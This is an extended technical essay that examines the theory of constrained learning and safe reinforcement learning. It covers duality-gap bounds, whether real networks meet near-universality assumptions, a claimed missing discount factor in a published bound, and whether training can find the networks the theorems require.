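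These are worst cases, and the multipliers can be far smaller. In one experiment, Chamon and colleagues trained an image classifier to do well on ordinary images and withstand small deliberate distortions. The multiplier on the second requirement rose above 200 early in training but ended between 0 and 0.5. If the final value is close to the optimal one, relaxing the requirement slightly would have gained little. But Δ also includes the multipliers of the stricter ideal problem, which nobody can observe.

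### Errors that accumulate over time

In reinforcement learning, a slightly different action can lead to a different state, where the agent acts differently again. Paternain and colleagues therefore need a bound on how far two similar policies can drift apart. They call a class of policies near-universal if for every policy π it contains a policy $\pi_\theta$ with

$$\max_s\int|\pi(a\mid s)-\pi_\theta(a\mid s)|\,da\le\nu.$$

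The distance between two policies in a state ranges from 0 to 2. At a distance of 0.01, they assign 0.5% of the probability differently.

Let $d_t$ be the same kind of distance between the two policies' distributions over states and actions at step t. Both agents start from the same distribution of states, so $d_0\le\nu$. At each later step, the distributions over states differ by at most $d_{t-1}$, since the environment responds to a given state and action in the same way under both policies. Choosing the next action adds at most ν. Therefore $d_t\le(t+1)\nu$, and the error grows at most linearly. Averaging over time with the discount weights $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$ gives the lemma for the occupancy measures:

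$$\int|\omega_\pi(s,a)-\omega_{\pi_\theta}(s,a)|\,ds\,da\le\frac{\nu}{1-\gamma}.$$

Paternain and colleagues present this as evidence that the errors do not build up into considerably different behavior, but that depends on the discount factor. With γ = 0.99 and ν = 0.01, the right side is 1, which would let the network spend half its discounted time differently from the ideal policy.

From this lemma they derive their main bound for networks. Let $P^\star$ now be the constrained optimum over all policies and $D_\theta^\star$ the dual value over network policies. If $B_0$ bounds the size of the main reward and B that of the others, then

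$$P^\star\ge D_\theta^\star\ge P^\star-\big(B_0+\|\mu\|_1B\big)\frac{\nu}{1-\gamma}.$$

The multipliers μ belong to the problem over all policies with every floor raised by Bν/(1 − γ), as in the supervised argument.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and the multipliers add up to 5. The highest possible value is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. By this formula, the loss is at most (1 + 5) × 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 6 out of 100 for a gap of 0.01, and at most 60 for a gap of 0.1.

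### A missing factor

Those figures are too optimistic, because the published bound is too small by a factor of 1/(1 − γ). The lemma concerns shares of time, and turning these into values requires dividing by 1 − γ. Paternain and colleagues do this in their proof of strong duality but not in the proof of this bound. For discounted sums, the loss is at most

$$\big(B_0+\|\mu\|_1B\big)\frac{\nu}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

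with multipliers for floors raised by Bν/(1 − γ)². In the example, a gap of 0.01 now allows a loss of 600 out of 100, so the bound says nothing. To limit the loss to 6, the gap must be 0.0001.

A small example confirms that the factor is needed. At each step an agent can stay, which pays 1, or leave, which ends all reward. Always staying earns 100. Suppose every policy in the class must give each action a probability of at least 0.5%, so that ν = 0.01. The best of them stays with probability 0.995 and earns

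$$\frac{0.995}{1-0.99\times0.995}=66.6.$$

If the constraints are easily met, the multipliers are zero, and the published bound allows a loss of only 1. The actual loss is 33.4, and the corrected bound allows 100. With ν = 0.0001, the actual loss is 0.5 and the corrected bound is 1, so the correction is not overly cautious here. The horizon is squared in the corrected bound because the agent has about 100 steps in which to make a mistake, and each mistake can lose it about 100 steps of reward.

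If the agent lost only the current step's reward by leaving, the same policy would earn 99.5. The parametrization gap does not distinguish these two cases, although whether an agent can recover from its mistakes is central to safety.

Later work has kept the smaller formula. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) contains the same bound. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to requirements on bad outcomes rather than averages. It gives a loss of order ν/(1 − γ), even though its definition of value includes the division by 1 − γ. *Safe and Sustainable Electric Bus Charging Scheduling with Constrained Hierarchical DRL* (2025) applies the argument to a charging scheduler, assuming that deep networks can model any policy to within a stated accuracy.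 The correction makes that assumption more demanding, whether or not real networks satisfy it.

### Strict safety requirements

Tight floors weaken the reinforcement-learning bound just as tight limits weaken the supervised one. With rewards from 0 to 1 and γ = 0.99, a gap of 0.0001 raises the floors by 1, and the multipliers add up to at most 100 divided by the margin that remains. If some policy clears the original floors by 21, the remaining margin is 20, so the multipliers add up to at most 5 and the loss is at most 6. If no policy clears them by more than 2, the multipliers can add up to 100 and the bound is 101, which is more than the agent could earn.

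Serious safety requirements can leave much less room than that. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* shows how to turn a requirement on whole runs, such as "remain in the safe region throughout the first T steps with probability 1 − δ", into a floor on discounted time in that region. The floor is

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\delta\gamma^{T}.$$

For 100 steps, δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the required score is 99.9963, while a policy that is never unsafe scores 100. The margin is therefore at most 0.0037. The corrected bound applies only if ν/(1 − γ)² is smaller than this margin, so ν must be below 0.0000004. The method makes averages useful for safety by requiring them to be nearly perfect, but the approximation bound is weakest for such strict constraints.

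In a navigation test from the same work, the multipliers stayed small. An agent had to reach a goal while avoiding several obstacles, with a required safety level of 99.9% for each. The multipliers ranged from 1.128 for the easiest obstacle to 2.835 for the hardest. Removing an obstacle and retraining raised the reward least for the easiest and most for the hardest, which fits the interpretation of a multiplier as a measure of how much its requirement reduces the reward. The test also shows that a strict requirement need not reduce the reward much when a safe route is only a modest detour.

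### A bound on the value, not on a policy

Both bounds compare optimal values, but the argument behind them also shows that, if the stricter problem has a solution, some network satisfies the original constraints and performs nearly as well as the ideal. The argument doesn't show how to find that network, so primal recovery remains a separate problem. The constraint violation needs its own bound, and in the analysis by Elenter and colleagues that bound shrinks only with the square root of ν.

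*Last-Iterate Convergence of General Parameterized Policies in Constrained MDPs* (2024) bounds both the lost reward and the constraint violation of the final policy. A bias term measures the limits of the policy class and is zero when the class is complete. Apart from an error that more samples can reduce, both bounds are proportional to the sixth root of this bias, so a bias of one in a million contributes 0.1 to each, before constants. This guarantee is more useful for safety than one on the value alone, but the bounds are small only if the class is extremely expressive.

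If no network can satisfy the constraints, the bounds are uninformative. Paternain and colleagues point out that their inequality still holds, because the multipliers of the problem with raised floors are infinite. In *Sufficiently Accurate Model Learning for Planning*, Zhang, Paternain and Ribeiro (2021) prove a similar bound for networks that predict how a physical system moves. They give the example of a developer who models a complicated system with a constant function. There may be no constant that is accurate enough, however much data the developer has.

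A developer who sees small multipliers in training may not notice that no network is admissible. Paternain and colleagues take the networks' own dual value to be minus infinity in that case, but it can be finite. Suppose a chatbot's average harm may not exceed 0.015 on questions about weapons or on questions about self-harm, and only two networks are available. One scores 0 on weapons and 0.02 on self-harm, and the other scores the reverse. Both have an unhelpfulness of 0.2. Neither is admissible, but their scores average 0.01 on each topic, which meets both limits. The dual value is therefore 0.2, with both multipliers at zero.

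### Experiments with coarser classes

Zhang and colleagues tested how the dual value changes with network size. Their networks learned to predict the motion of a simulated object under friction that varied with position, with a limit on the average error near the target. The four networks had two hidden layers, ranging from 2 and 1 neurons to 16 and 8. Each was trained on 100 to 15,000 samples, with 15 random data sets for each combination. As the networks and samples grew, the final Lagrangian values gathered around the optimum of 0.04. Small samples could give values near zero because the networks overfitted, and the smallest network had a median of 0.21 with 10,000 samples. The trend agrees with the theory but does not test the size of the bound. Zhang and colleagues say the quantities in the bound are generally hard to estimate, and suggest enlarging the network and the data set until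 performance is good enough.

Paternain and colleagues tested an agent in a gridworld, a simulated map of square cells on which it could move up, down, left or right. The agent had to cross one of two bridges to reach a goal. It lost 1 point for each step outside the goal and gained 10 for reaching it. The shorter route used an unsafe bridge, which the agent had to avoid with 99% probability.

One experiment used a policy table with a separate entry for every cell and compared two ways of choosing the policy between multiplier updates. With an exact best response, computed by a shortest-path algorithm, the duality gap nearly vanished. With only one gradient step, the gap fell more slowly, and the paper's theory predicts that it settles near zero without reaching it. The agent learned to use the safe bridge in both cases.

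They then merged neighboring cells into blocks and required the policy to use the same action probabilities throughout each block. The duality gap grew as the blocks became larger, and with very large blocks the agent could not learn a successful policy.

Paternain and colleagues attribute this to a larger ν, but their definition of ν does not explain the gradual change. Suppose an ideal policy always goes up in one cell and right in its neighbor. If the two cells are merged, the nearest shared policy chooses each direction half the time, at a distance of 1 from the ideal in both cells. A single merger therefore makes ν at least 1, which makes the bound useless. With four actions, ν cannot exceed 1.5, however large the blocks are.

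The argument with stricter limits requires much less than this definition does. It only needs a network close to one particular policy, the best one under the raised floors. Barthakur and Chamon make a similar assumption for supervised learning. Merging two cells doesn't widen the gap from that policy if the policy moves the same way in both. Larger blocks are more likely to combine cells that need different moves, so this gap would tend to grow with block size, as the duality gap did in the experiment.

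## Do real networks satisfy the near-universality assumption?

The bounds on the duality gap are useful only if ν is small. Papers usually justify this assumption by citing universal approximation theorems, as Boero and colleagues do for sufficiently wide networks, but those theorems prove less than the bounds require. If a network must approximate every function or policy in an ideal class, ν is large for any network simple enough to learn from data. The assumption is easier to defend for convex losses. In the other cases, the proofs need only a good approximation of one or two functions, which a developer could at least partly check.

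### Existence without a size

Cybenko and, independently, Hornik, Stinchcombe and White published the best-known universal approximation theorems in 1989. Let g be a continuous function on a compact set K, such as the points whose coordinates all lie between 0 and 1. For every ε > 0, there is a network f with one hidden layer such that

$$\max_{x\in K}|g(x)-f(x)|\le\varepsilon.$$

Almost any non-polynomial activation function works. Later versions fix the width and let the depth grow. Hanin and Sellke showed in 2017 that with ReLU units, which output the larger of their input and zero, a width of one more than the number of inputs is enough.

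These theorems put no limit on the size of the network. The forum survey *Approximation is expensive, but the lunch is cheap* adds that Weierstrass proved the same property for polynomials in 1885, so this property can't be what sets neural networks apart. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) stresses, an approximation theorem is about which functions exist, not whether training can find them.

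A universal approximation theorem also lets the network be chosen after the function, with whatever size is needed to approximate it. The safety theorems fix the network's architecture first and then require it to come within ν of every function in the class.

### How the size grows with accuracy

Some approximation theorems cover a whole class of functions with one architecture, but only if the functions are smooth. One such class contains the functions of d inputs between 0 and 1 whose derivatives up to order s are at most 1. A network that can approximate all of them to within ν needs roughly $\nu^{-d/s}$ parameters. With 10 inputs and two derivatives, that is $10^{10}$ parameters for ν = 0.01 and $10^{20}$ for ν = 0.0001, the accuracy required for the corrected reinforcement-learning bound to limit the loss to 6 out of 100.

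Yarotsky proved in 2017 that a ReLU architecture, however deep, needs at least about $\nu^{-d/(2s)}$ parameters to cover this class, which is still $10^{10}$ for ν = 0.0001. For a small image of 28 by 28 pixels, which has 784 inputs, the first formula gives $10^{784}$ for ν = 0.01.

Real networks handle images well, so the functions that matter in practice must have more structure than a couple of derivatives. If the inputs lie on a smooth surface of lower dimension, that dimension replaces d in the exponent. Barron showed in 1993 that a network with one hidden layer can approximate a function that oscillates only moderately with about $(C/\nu)^2$ units, where d does not appear in the exponent. The constant C measures the oscillation and is the average frequency weighted by the size of the function's Fourier transform. Functions built from simpler ones also need relatively few units. If a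 function of 10 inputs combines them two at a time in a tree of nine smooth two-input functions, a deep network with the same structure needs about $9\nu^{-2/s}$ units.

The table compares rough sizes for 10 inputs, with s = 2, C = 1 and other constants left out.

| ν | Any function with two bounded derivatives | Barron function | Tree of two-input functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 100 | 90 |
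| 0.01 | $10^{10}$ | 10,000 | 900 |
| 0.0001 | $10^{20}$ | $10^{8}$ | 90,000 |

The Barron column looks better than it is because C can grow exponentially with the number of inputs (*Approximation is expensive, but the lunch is cheap*). Also, a function that a small network can approximate may still need many samples to learn. *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators* (2025) discusses functions that networks approximate quickly as parameters are added, but for which the best guaranteed error shrinks more slowly as samples are added.

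More importantly, the ideal classes in the safety theorems also contain functions without such structure. Strong duality for nonconvex losses requires a decomposable class, meaning one that includes any function made by patching together two of its members on different parts of the input space. Patched functions can be discontinuous, whereas Barron functions are continuous. Restricting the ideal class to Barron functions would make ν small, but the proof of strong duality would no longer work.

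### Coming close to every function at once

Chamon and colleagues measure ν by average distance, which sounds lenient. For a decomposable class, it isn't lenient enough. Suppose the class contains the constants 0 and 1, and therefore every function φ that takes only those two values. For a network f with outputs between 0 and 1,

$$|\phi(x)-f(x)|=\tfrac12-(2\phi(x)-1)\big(f(x)-\tfrac12\big).$$

If we divide the inputs into N small regions of equal probability and set φ to 0 or 1 in each by a fair coin toss, the last term, averaged over the inputs, measures how well the best network can match the coin tosses. This is essentially the Rademacher complexity, a standard measure of how easily a class fits noise. It shrinks to zero as N grows if the class satisfies the usual conditions for learning from data. So some φ is almost ½ away from every network in the class. A model that always outputs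 ½ is at most ½ away from any φ.

By this measure, a learnable network is no closer to universal than a constant function. The result quantifies the conflict that Rahimi and colleagues describe between the large function class required for strong duality and the small one required for learning.

Policies have a similar problem. Paternain and colleagues measure the gap between a policy and a network's approximation of it as the largest distance between the two in any state, on a scale from 0 to 2, and their gap covers all policies. Suppose the state is a position s, and a policy steers left when s < 0 and right when s ≥ 0. Let p(s) be the probability that a network steers left, and assume it varies continuously with s. The distance between the policy and the network is 2(1 − p(s)) when s < 0 and at least 2p(s) when s ≥ 0. As s approaches 0, these expressions approach 2(1 − p(0)) and 2p(0),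 which add up to 2, so at least one of these limits is 1 or more. The gap is therefore at least 1 for any continuous network, however large.

With n actions, the result is worse because a policy can switch among all n of them arbitrarily close to one state, and in that state the network must give some action a probability of at most 1/n. This makes ν at least 2(1 − 1/n), or 1.5 for four actions. A policy that always picks an action uniformly at random does just as well.

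Paternain and colleagues' lemma bounds a distance that can't exceed 2, but at ν = 1 and γ = 0.99 the bound is 100. They defend their definition of near-universality as milder than uniform approximation, a property deep networks are known to have. But the theorems they cite for that property are about continuous functions, and their class contains every policy, including discontinuous ones. This objection doesn't carry over to language models, because prompts are discrete, but a counting argument takes its place.

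Continuous actions add a limitation unrelated to network size. Paternain and colleagues concede that the networks in the literature are not necessarily universal approximators of distributions, because their output is usually just a mean and sometimes a variance. For steering, a typical network outputs a bell curve over angles. If the ideal policy swerves sharply left or right with equal probability, a single bell curve can match only one of the two options, which leaves a distance of about 1. Because the distance compares probabilities and ignores how similar the actions are, an ideal policy that always chooses one exact angle is at a distance of 2 from every bell curve, even one so narrow that the car would drive the same way.

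### When jumps matter for safety

Ideal policies that jump can arise in practical control problems. In *Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zou, Lyu and colleagues (2024) studied vehicles that must pass an obstacle on one side or the other. They proved that if the starting positions surround the obstacle and all routes must end in the same simple goal region, every policy whose action depends continuously on the state violates the constraint from some starting position. As the starting position varies, the route has to switch from one side of the obstacle to the other, and under a continuous policy some route in between hits the obstacle.

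In their simulation, networks with continuous policies steered left from the left side of the road and right from the right side, but went almost straight ahead near the center. Starting at the exact center and 1 centimeter to either side was enough to show the problem. On a real robot moving at 0.3 meters per second, the continuous policy avoided the obstacle when the robot started from the sides but hit it when the robot started in the middle. Zou and colleagues solved this with a network that outputs a mixture of several bell curves. The vehicle follows the curve with the largest weight, so its action can jump.

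The value of ν does not separate the safe designs from the unsafe ones here. A network that outputs a probability for each maneuver can shift gradually from "left" to "right" as the starting position changes. In the center it picks each maneuver with probability ½, and either one is safe if the vehicle sticks to it. Both this network and the one that drives straight into the obstacle are at a distance of at least 1 from the ideal policy.

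The unsafe starting positions were also a tiny fraction of the total, and Zou and colleagues report that the continuous policy appeared safe in the usual evaluation from random starting positions. Their constraint must hold from every starting position, whereas most of the theorems only limit average harm. Their result does not contradict those theorems, because a rare collision can be compatible with such a limit.

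### Why convex losses are easier

For convex losses, the theorem of Chamon and colleagues does not need a decomposable class. It compares networks only with the closed convex hull of their own class. The class of constant functions is convex, so it has ν = 0. A small ν in this sense means the duality gap is small, but does not imply that the networks can do the task.

A random-sampling argument, also the basis of Barron's rate, shows how large a network has to be. Suppose each network in the class is an average of n smaller networks whose outputs lie between −B and B. Any function in the convex hull is then a weighted average of such small networks, possibly a very large number of them. Draw n at random, with probabilities equal to their weights, and average them. At each input, the variance of the result is at most B²/n, so the average distance from the target is at most $B/\sqrt n$. If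 the same draw has to work for the m + 1 data distributions of a problem with m constraints, the bound becomes

$$\nu\le B\sqrt{\frac{m+1}{n}}.$$

With B = 1 and one constraint, 20,000 small networks give ν = 0.01, regardless of the number of inputs. Near-universality is therefore practical for convex losses, at least at moderate accuracy.

However, the limit on the outputs is essential. Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender (2018), in *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks*, proved that no finite ν is large enough for networks of one fixed architecture with no limit on the weights, if distance means the largest difference at any input. Their result holds for common activation functions such as ReLU and the sigmoid.

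This is because scaling a network's last layer scales its output. Suppose every function φ in the convex hull were within ν of some network. The hull also contains 1,000φ, so dividing the output of a network within ν of 1,000φ by 1,000 would give a network within ν/1,000 of φ. Larger factors would bring the distance as close to zero as one likes. The networks could then approximate any average of networks, and Petersen and colleagues show that this would let them approximate every continuous function, which a fixed architecture with these activation functions can't do. The same reasoning applies to average distance when the data are spread over the whole input region.

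Networks like these can therefore satisfy the closeness assumption of Chamon and colleagues only if their weights are bounded. The theorem of Boero and colleagues covers constraints that must hold for almost every input, so it needs a bound on both the largest and the average difference. A wide network with bounded weights can meet that condition, but the universal approximation theorem that they cite doesn't establish this. If the weights are unrestricted, widening such a network doesn't help, because no finite ν is large enough at any fixed width.

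Another way to get a convex class is to train only the last layer, an approach used in some recent "practical existence theorems". These theorems prove that a suitable network exists and that solving a specified training problem finds it from a stated number of samples. In *Learning smooth functions in high dimensions* (2024), the fixed layers imitate polynomials, and minimizing a regularized squared error over the last layer gives near-optimal accuracy. *Reconstruction of frequency-localized functions from pointwise samples via least squares* (2025) gives explicit bounds on width, depth and sample size for functions whose energy is concentrated in a limited range of frequencies.

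These results are much closer to a usable guarantee than universal approximation is, but they concern fitting a single function by least squares, without constraints. A network with only its last layer trained is also just a linear model on fixed features, which leaves out most of what people mean by deep learning. The set of functions such a model can represent is convex, so the hard part of the duality theory isn't needed.

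### One good approximation instead of all of them

For nonconvex losses and for policies, the best reply is that the proofs never use most of the approximations they assume. If a network only has to come close to one optimal function, as Barthakur and Chamon assume, measuring the distance on average makes the assumption much easier to satisfy. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the optimal function jumps from 0 to 1 at some point. A network whose output rises in a straight line from 0 to 1, over an interval of width w centered on the jump, has an average distance of w/4 from that function. A slope of 25 (w = 0.04) gives an average distance of 0.01, and a slope of 2,500 (w = 0.0004) gives 0.0001. The largest difference is ½ in both cases.

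Petersen and colleagues show that networks of a fixed size can approach a jump in this way, but only if their weights grow without limit. Higher accuracy therefore requires a steeper network, which generally needs more data. An ideal function defined piecewise over thousands of scattered regions could still require an enormous network.

The argument of Paternain and colleagues can be weakened in two ways. Their proof fixes the multipliers at the solution of the networks' dual problem and imitates only a best response π at those multipliers. And when the proof of their lemma adds up the errors, each new error comes from a state that π actually visits. The largest distance over all states can therefore give way to a discounted average along the path of π,

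$$\bar\nu=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb E_{s_t\sim\pi}\Big[\int|\pi(a\mid s_t)-\pi_\theta(a\mid s_t)|\,da\Big].$$

The rest of the proof still holds with $\bar\nu$ in place of ν. Suppose a policy jumps between two actions, and the network changes linearly from one to the other over a narrow band of states. The distance averages ½ across the band. If π spends 1% of its time there, evenly spread, $\bar\nu$ is 0.005, while the original ν is at least 1. The corrected bound still multiplies $\bar\nu$ by 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 at γ = 0.99. Reducing $\bar\nu$ to 0.0001 would require π to spend no more than 0.02% of its time in the band.

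One can also do without distances between functions altogether. In the supervised notation, let $d(\mu)$ and $\tilde d(\mu)$ be the lowest Lagrangian values that networks and ideal functions reach at multipliers μ. Suppose that at the networks' own optimal multipliers μ*, the difference is at most δ. Then

$$\tilde D^\star\le D^\star=d(\mu^\star)\le\tilde d(\mu^\star)+\delta\le\tilde D^\star+\delta.$$

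The networks' dual value is therefore within δ of the ideal one. This condition requires that a network can do nearly as well as an ideal function on one weighted loss, which is much more reasonable to expect than closeness to every function. But it controls only the dual value. Showing that some network also meets the limits still requires a network close to the optimum of the problem with stricter limits.

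Rahimi and colleagues use a similar idea for kernel methods, which build functions by adding up measures of similarity between inputs. Their "Tikhonov complexity" is based on the smallest norm a kernel function needs to bring the Lagrangian, at the multipliers the learner selects, within ε of its minimum. They prove that it is finite, and under a further smoothness condition the required sample size is polynomial in 1/ε. The learner may use functions of larger norm as the data grow, so the error in the optimal value has no fixed floor, a benefit that a fixed-size network does not get.

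### Attempts to measure ν

Published values of ν are hard to find. Paternain and colleagues report no ν for the policies in their gridworld experiment. Boero and colleagues do not measure either of their approximation constants in their classifier experiment. *Unrolled Neural Networks for Constrained Optimization* (2026), which studies networks whose layers imitate the steps of an optimization algorithm, assumes that the conditions of constrained learning theory hold and combines the approximation and finite-sample errors in one unspecified term.

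Measuring the original ν would be pointless for a continuous policy network, since it is at least 1 by the jump argument. Measuring the difference δ is more promising. A developer could keep the multipliers from the end of training, train a series of larger networks on the same weighted loss, and measure how much lower the Lagrangian gets. Zhang and colleagues came close to this in their experiment on predicting motion. With 10,000 samples, the median Lagrangian of their smallest network was 0.17 above the optimum. That difference is only a rough indication of δ, because it includes errors from training and limited data, and they did not hold the multipliers fixed.

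For policies, the largest of these networks could stand in for the ideal best response. The developer would train a network of the intended size to imitate the largest one, then estimate $\bar\nu$ by averaging the remaining distance between their policies over the states that the largest network visits.

Neither test would give a guaranteed bound. The estimate of δ may be too low if the largest network also falls short of the ideal, or too high if training doesn't bring the small network to its own best performance. But a large estimate that persisted after careful training would be good evidence that the network is too small for the theorem to guarantee much about it.

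## Can training find the networks the theorems need?

A network close to the ideal function is useful only if training finds it, and a method based on multipliers needs a new network each time the multipliers change. Most convergence proofs simply assume that training succeeds. Paternain and colleagues assume that there is a single δ such that, for every choice of multipliers μ, their reinforcement-learning algorithm returns a network policy $\hat\pi_\mu$ with

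$$L(\hat\pi_\mu,\mu)\ge d_\theta(\mu)-\delta,$$

where $d_\theta(\mu)$ is the highest Lagrangian value that any network policy reaches. Theorists call a subroutine with such a guarantee an oracle. Chamon and colleagues assume the same for supervised learning, with a tolerance ρ, and the algorithm that Elenter and colleagues analyze needs an exact best response at every step. The comparison is with the best network, so δ measures optimization error alone. Enlarging the network lowers the parametrization gap ν but need not lower δ.

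Paternain and colleagues defend the assumption by noting that standard reinforcement-learning algorithms perform well. This is weak evidence, because a policy can perform well and still fall far short of the unknown maximum.

### Where the training error enters

The method changes each multiplier in proportion to how far the current policy is from the corresponding floor $c_i$. Let $\mu^\star$ be the best multipliers for the network class. The returned policy is within δ of the best at μ, and it can't beat the best at $\mu^\star$, so

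$$d_\theta(\mu)-d_\theta(\mu^\star)\le\sum_i(\mu_i-\mu_i^\star)\big(V_i(\hat\pi_\mu)-c_i\big)+\delta.$$

As long as $d_\theta(\mu)$ is more than δ too high, the sum on the right is positive. A small enough step then moves the multipliers closer to $\mu^\star$. From this, Paternain and colleagues show that for any ε > 0 and step size η, the method needs at most $\|\mu_0-\mu^\star\|^2/(2\eta\varepsilon)$ steps to reach multipliers with

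$$d_\theta(\mu)\le P^\star+\tfrac{\eta B}{2}+\delta+\varepsilon.$$

Here $\mu_0$ is the starting point, and B bounds the squared size of the constraint measurements. Smaller steps reduce the second term and more steps reduce ε, but δ remains however long the method runs.

The same inequality, summed over the steps, bounds the average dual value by the average training error. A few bad rounds of training therefore have little effect, but training that fails over a range of multipliers can make the search fail even if it works perfectly at $\mu^\star$. In the earlier example with policies A and B and their mixtures, the best admissible reward is 0.5 and $\mu^\star$ is 1. Suppose training returns B whenever the multiplier is below 0.5 and an exact best response otherwise. The search starts at zero, so training returns B. Because B is well within the limit, the multiplier never rises to the values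 for which training works, and the method keeps returning B, with a reward of 0.

Using one δ for every multiplier is also a stronger assumption than it appears, because an error in a constraint is scaled by that constraint's multiplier in the Lagrangian. In the chatbot example, the multiplier on harm can be as high as 200. At that value, a model that is as helpful as the best response but has 0.001 more harm has a Lagrangian error of 0.2. As the multiplier grows without limit, training must come ever closer to the least harm the class can achieve to stay within a fixed tolerance. Capping the multipliers avoids this, and strict feasibility provides a suitable cap.

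A better argument for the assumption than the one Paternain and colleagues give is that successive rounds of training are similar, so each can start from the previous model. If harm ranges from 0 to 1, a model within ρ of the best response is within ρ + Δ of the new best response after the multiplier changes by Δ. Each round then has to remove only the small error added by the last change in the multiplier. The argument fails when the best response switches abruptly, as it does from A to B at a multiplier of 1 if the system cannot mix them. A model that behaves like A then gets further from the best response as the multiplier rises, and training may find no sequence of small improvements that leads to B.

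### Hard training problems

No efficient algorithm can be an exact oracle for every data set unless P = NP. Blum and Rivest proved in 1988 that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network of three threshold units can fit a given set of labeled examples. Manurangsi and Reichman showed in 2018 that minimizing the squared error of a single ReLU unit is NP-hard. Tolerating some error or training a larger network than the data require can make these problems easier.

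A larger network doesn't always help, though. In 2022, Chen, Gollakota, Klivans and Meka showed that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can learn all ReLU networks with two hidden layers, even when the inputs are normally distributed and the labels have no noise. This holds whatever kind of model the algorithm returns. These worst-case results show that a proof of the oracle assumption must use some property of the data, but not that ordinary data are hard to learn from.

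Parities are an example of functions that networks can represent but gradient descent cannot learn. Each input is a string of d bits, written as +1 or −1, and the label is the product of the bits in some hidden subset S. A network with one hidden layer and about d ReLU units can compute any such function exactly. The data also contain enough information to identify S, since Gaussian elimination can do so from slightly more than d examples.

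But the gradient contains almost none of it. Write $h_S$ for the parity and p for the network's output. With a squared loss, the only part of the gradient that depends on S is the average of $h_S(x)\,\partial p(x)$, where ∂p is the derivative of the output with respect to a weight. Parities of different subsets are uncorrelated, so

$$\sum_S\big(\mathbb E[h_S(x)\,\partial p(x)]\big)^2\le\mathbb E\big[(\partial p(x))^2\big].$$

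This total is divided among $2^d$ subsets, so for a typical S, the informative part of the gradient is at most about $2^{-d/2}$ times the typical size of ∂p. With 50 bits that is $3\times10^{-8}$, which is smaller than the relative rounding error of single-precision arithmetic. Estimating it would take about $10^{15}$ random examples. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah published this argument in 2017, and in their experiments training did no better than random guessing once there were about 30 bits. But Barak and colleagues showed in 2022 that stochastic gradient descent can learn a parity of k of the d bits in roughly $d^{O(k)}$ steps, which is practical when k is small.

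As an artificial example, suppose a chatbot's questions are dangerous exactly when such a 50-bit parity is −1. The class contains a network that refuses exactly the dangerous questions, so it does no harm and loses no helpfulness. A network trained by gradient descent would get no usable signal about which questions are dangerous, so it could do little better than refuse every question with the same probability r. Its unhelpfulness on safe questions would be r, and its harm on dangerous ones would be 1 − r. For any multiplier of at least 1, its Lagrangian would then be at least 1 above the minimum. It could meet a harm limit of 0.01 only by refusing at least 99% of all questions.

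A related function takes two bit strings and outputs the parity of the number of positions where both have a 1. *Learnability of the Boolean Innerproduct in Deep Neural Networks* studies a deep network that computes this function exactly with exponentially fewer neurons than the corresponding shallow network. In simulations, the deep network was much harder to train. Adding a few neurons, mainly in the first hidden layer, made training easier, and a first layer designed for the problem made the extra neurons unnecessary. This fits the common practice of training networks that are larger than the task needs.

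### Very wide networks

Researchers can prove that gradient descent succeeds if the network is extremely wide. Du, Zhai, Póczos and Singh proved in 2018 that it drives the squared training error of a ReLU network with one hidden layer to zero, with high probability, if the width is at least of order $n^6$ for n training examples. For 1,000 examples, that is $10^{18}$ units, ignoring constants. Later proofs require far less width. For classification, Ji and Telgarsky showed in 2019 that a width growing as a power of log n is enough if a certain set of random features separates the classes by a margin.

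These proofs work because the weights w of a very wide network hardly move from their random starting values $w_0$. Throughout training, the output is then close to

$$f(x;w)\approx f(x;w_0)+\nabla_wf(x;w_0)\cdot(w-w_0).$$

This is linear in the weights, so a loss that is convex in the outputs is also nearly convex in the weights, and gradient descent has no bad local minimum to get stuck in. The network behaves like a linear model with the derivatives at $w_0$ as its fixed features.

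For constrained learning, the proofs are least informative for nonconvex losses, where they are most needed. With convex losses, the Lagrangian is convex in the outputs for every set of multipliers, so a similar argument could plausibly justify the oracle, but a linear model with convex losses doesn't need the hard part of the duality theory. With nonconvex losses, such as a smoothed limit on the share of applicants rejected, training can be nonconvex even when the model is linear in its weights.

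Practical networks also seem to depend on learning new features. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach reported in 2019 that image networks performed worse when forced into the near-linear regime. In 2018, Chizat and Bach showed that infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer can reach a global optimum while their features change, but their theorem doesn't specify a finite width that is sufficient.

### What trained networks reach in experiments

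In *The gap between theory and practice in function approximation*, Adcock and Dexter (2020) tested how close ordinary training comes to the accuracy predicted by approximation theory. They trained fully connected ReLU networks of many widths and depths on known functions, with up to about 1,000 random samples and 20 runs per setting. They used Adam, a common variant of stochastic gradient descent, because it did best of the optimizers they tried. They compared the networks with compressed sensing, which fits the samples with a polynomial that has few large coefficients.

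| Target function | Best trained networks | Compressed sensing |
|---|---|---|
| Very smooth, 8 inputs | At most 3 correct digits | Nearly 8 correct digits |
| Less smooth, 8 inputs | Error of about 0.004 | Error of about 0.02 |
| Jump from 0 to 1 across a plane, up to 4 inputs | At most 2 correct digits | Does not converge with 2 or 4 inputs |

The first row is the clearest sign of a gap. Adcock and Dexter also prove a practical existence theorem that matches the guarantees of compressed sensing up to constants, so the limitation lies in standard architectures and training. Their stopping rule explains part of the shortfall. Most runs used single precision and stopped at a mean squared loss of $5\times10^{-7}$, a typical error of 0.0007, or about three digits of accuracy. But in double precision, with a tolerance a billion times smaller, the networks still rarely got beyond four digits.

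Some networks fitted the samples to the required tolerance but still had large spikes between them. Such a run would meet the requirements for an oracle for the sample Lagrangian. The experiment therefore measures optimization and estimation error together, and better optimization alone would not remove the gap. *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning* (2021) supports this by using bounds on the number of samples any method needs to prove that such a gap exists.

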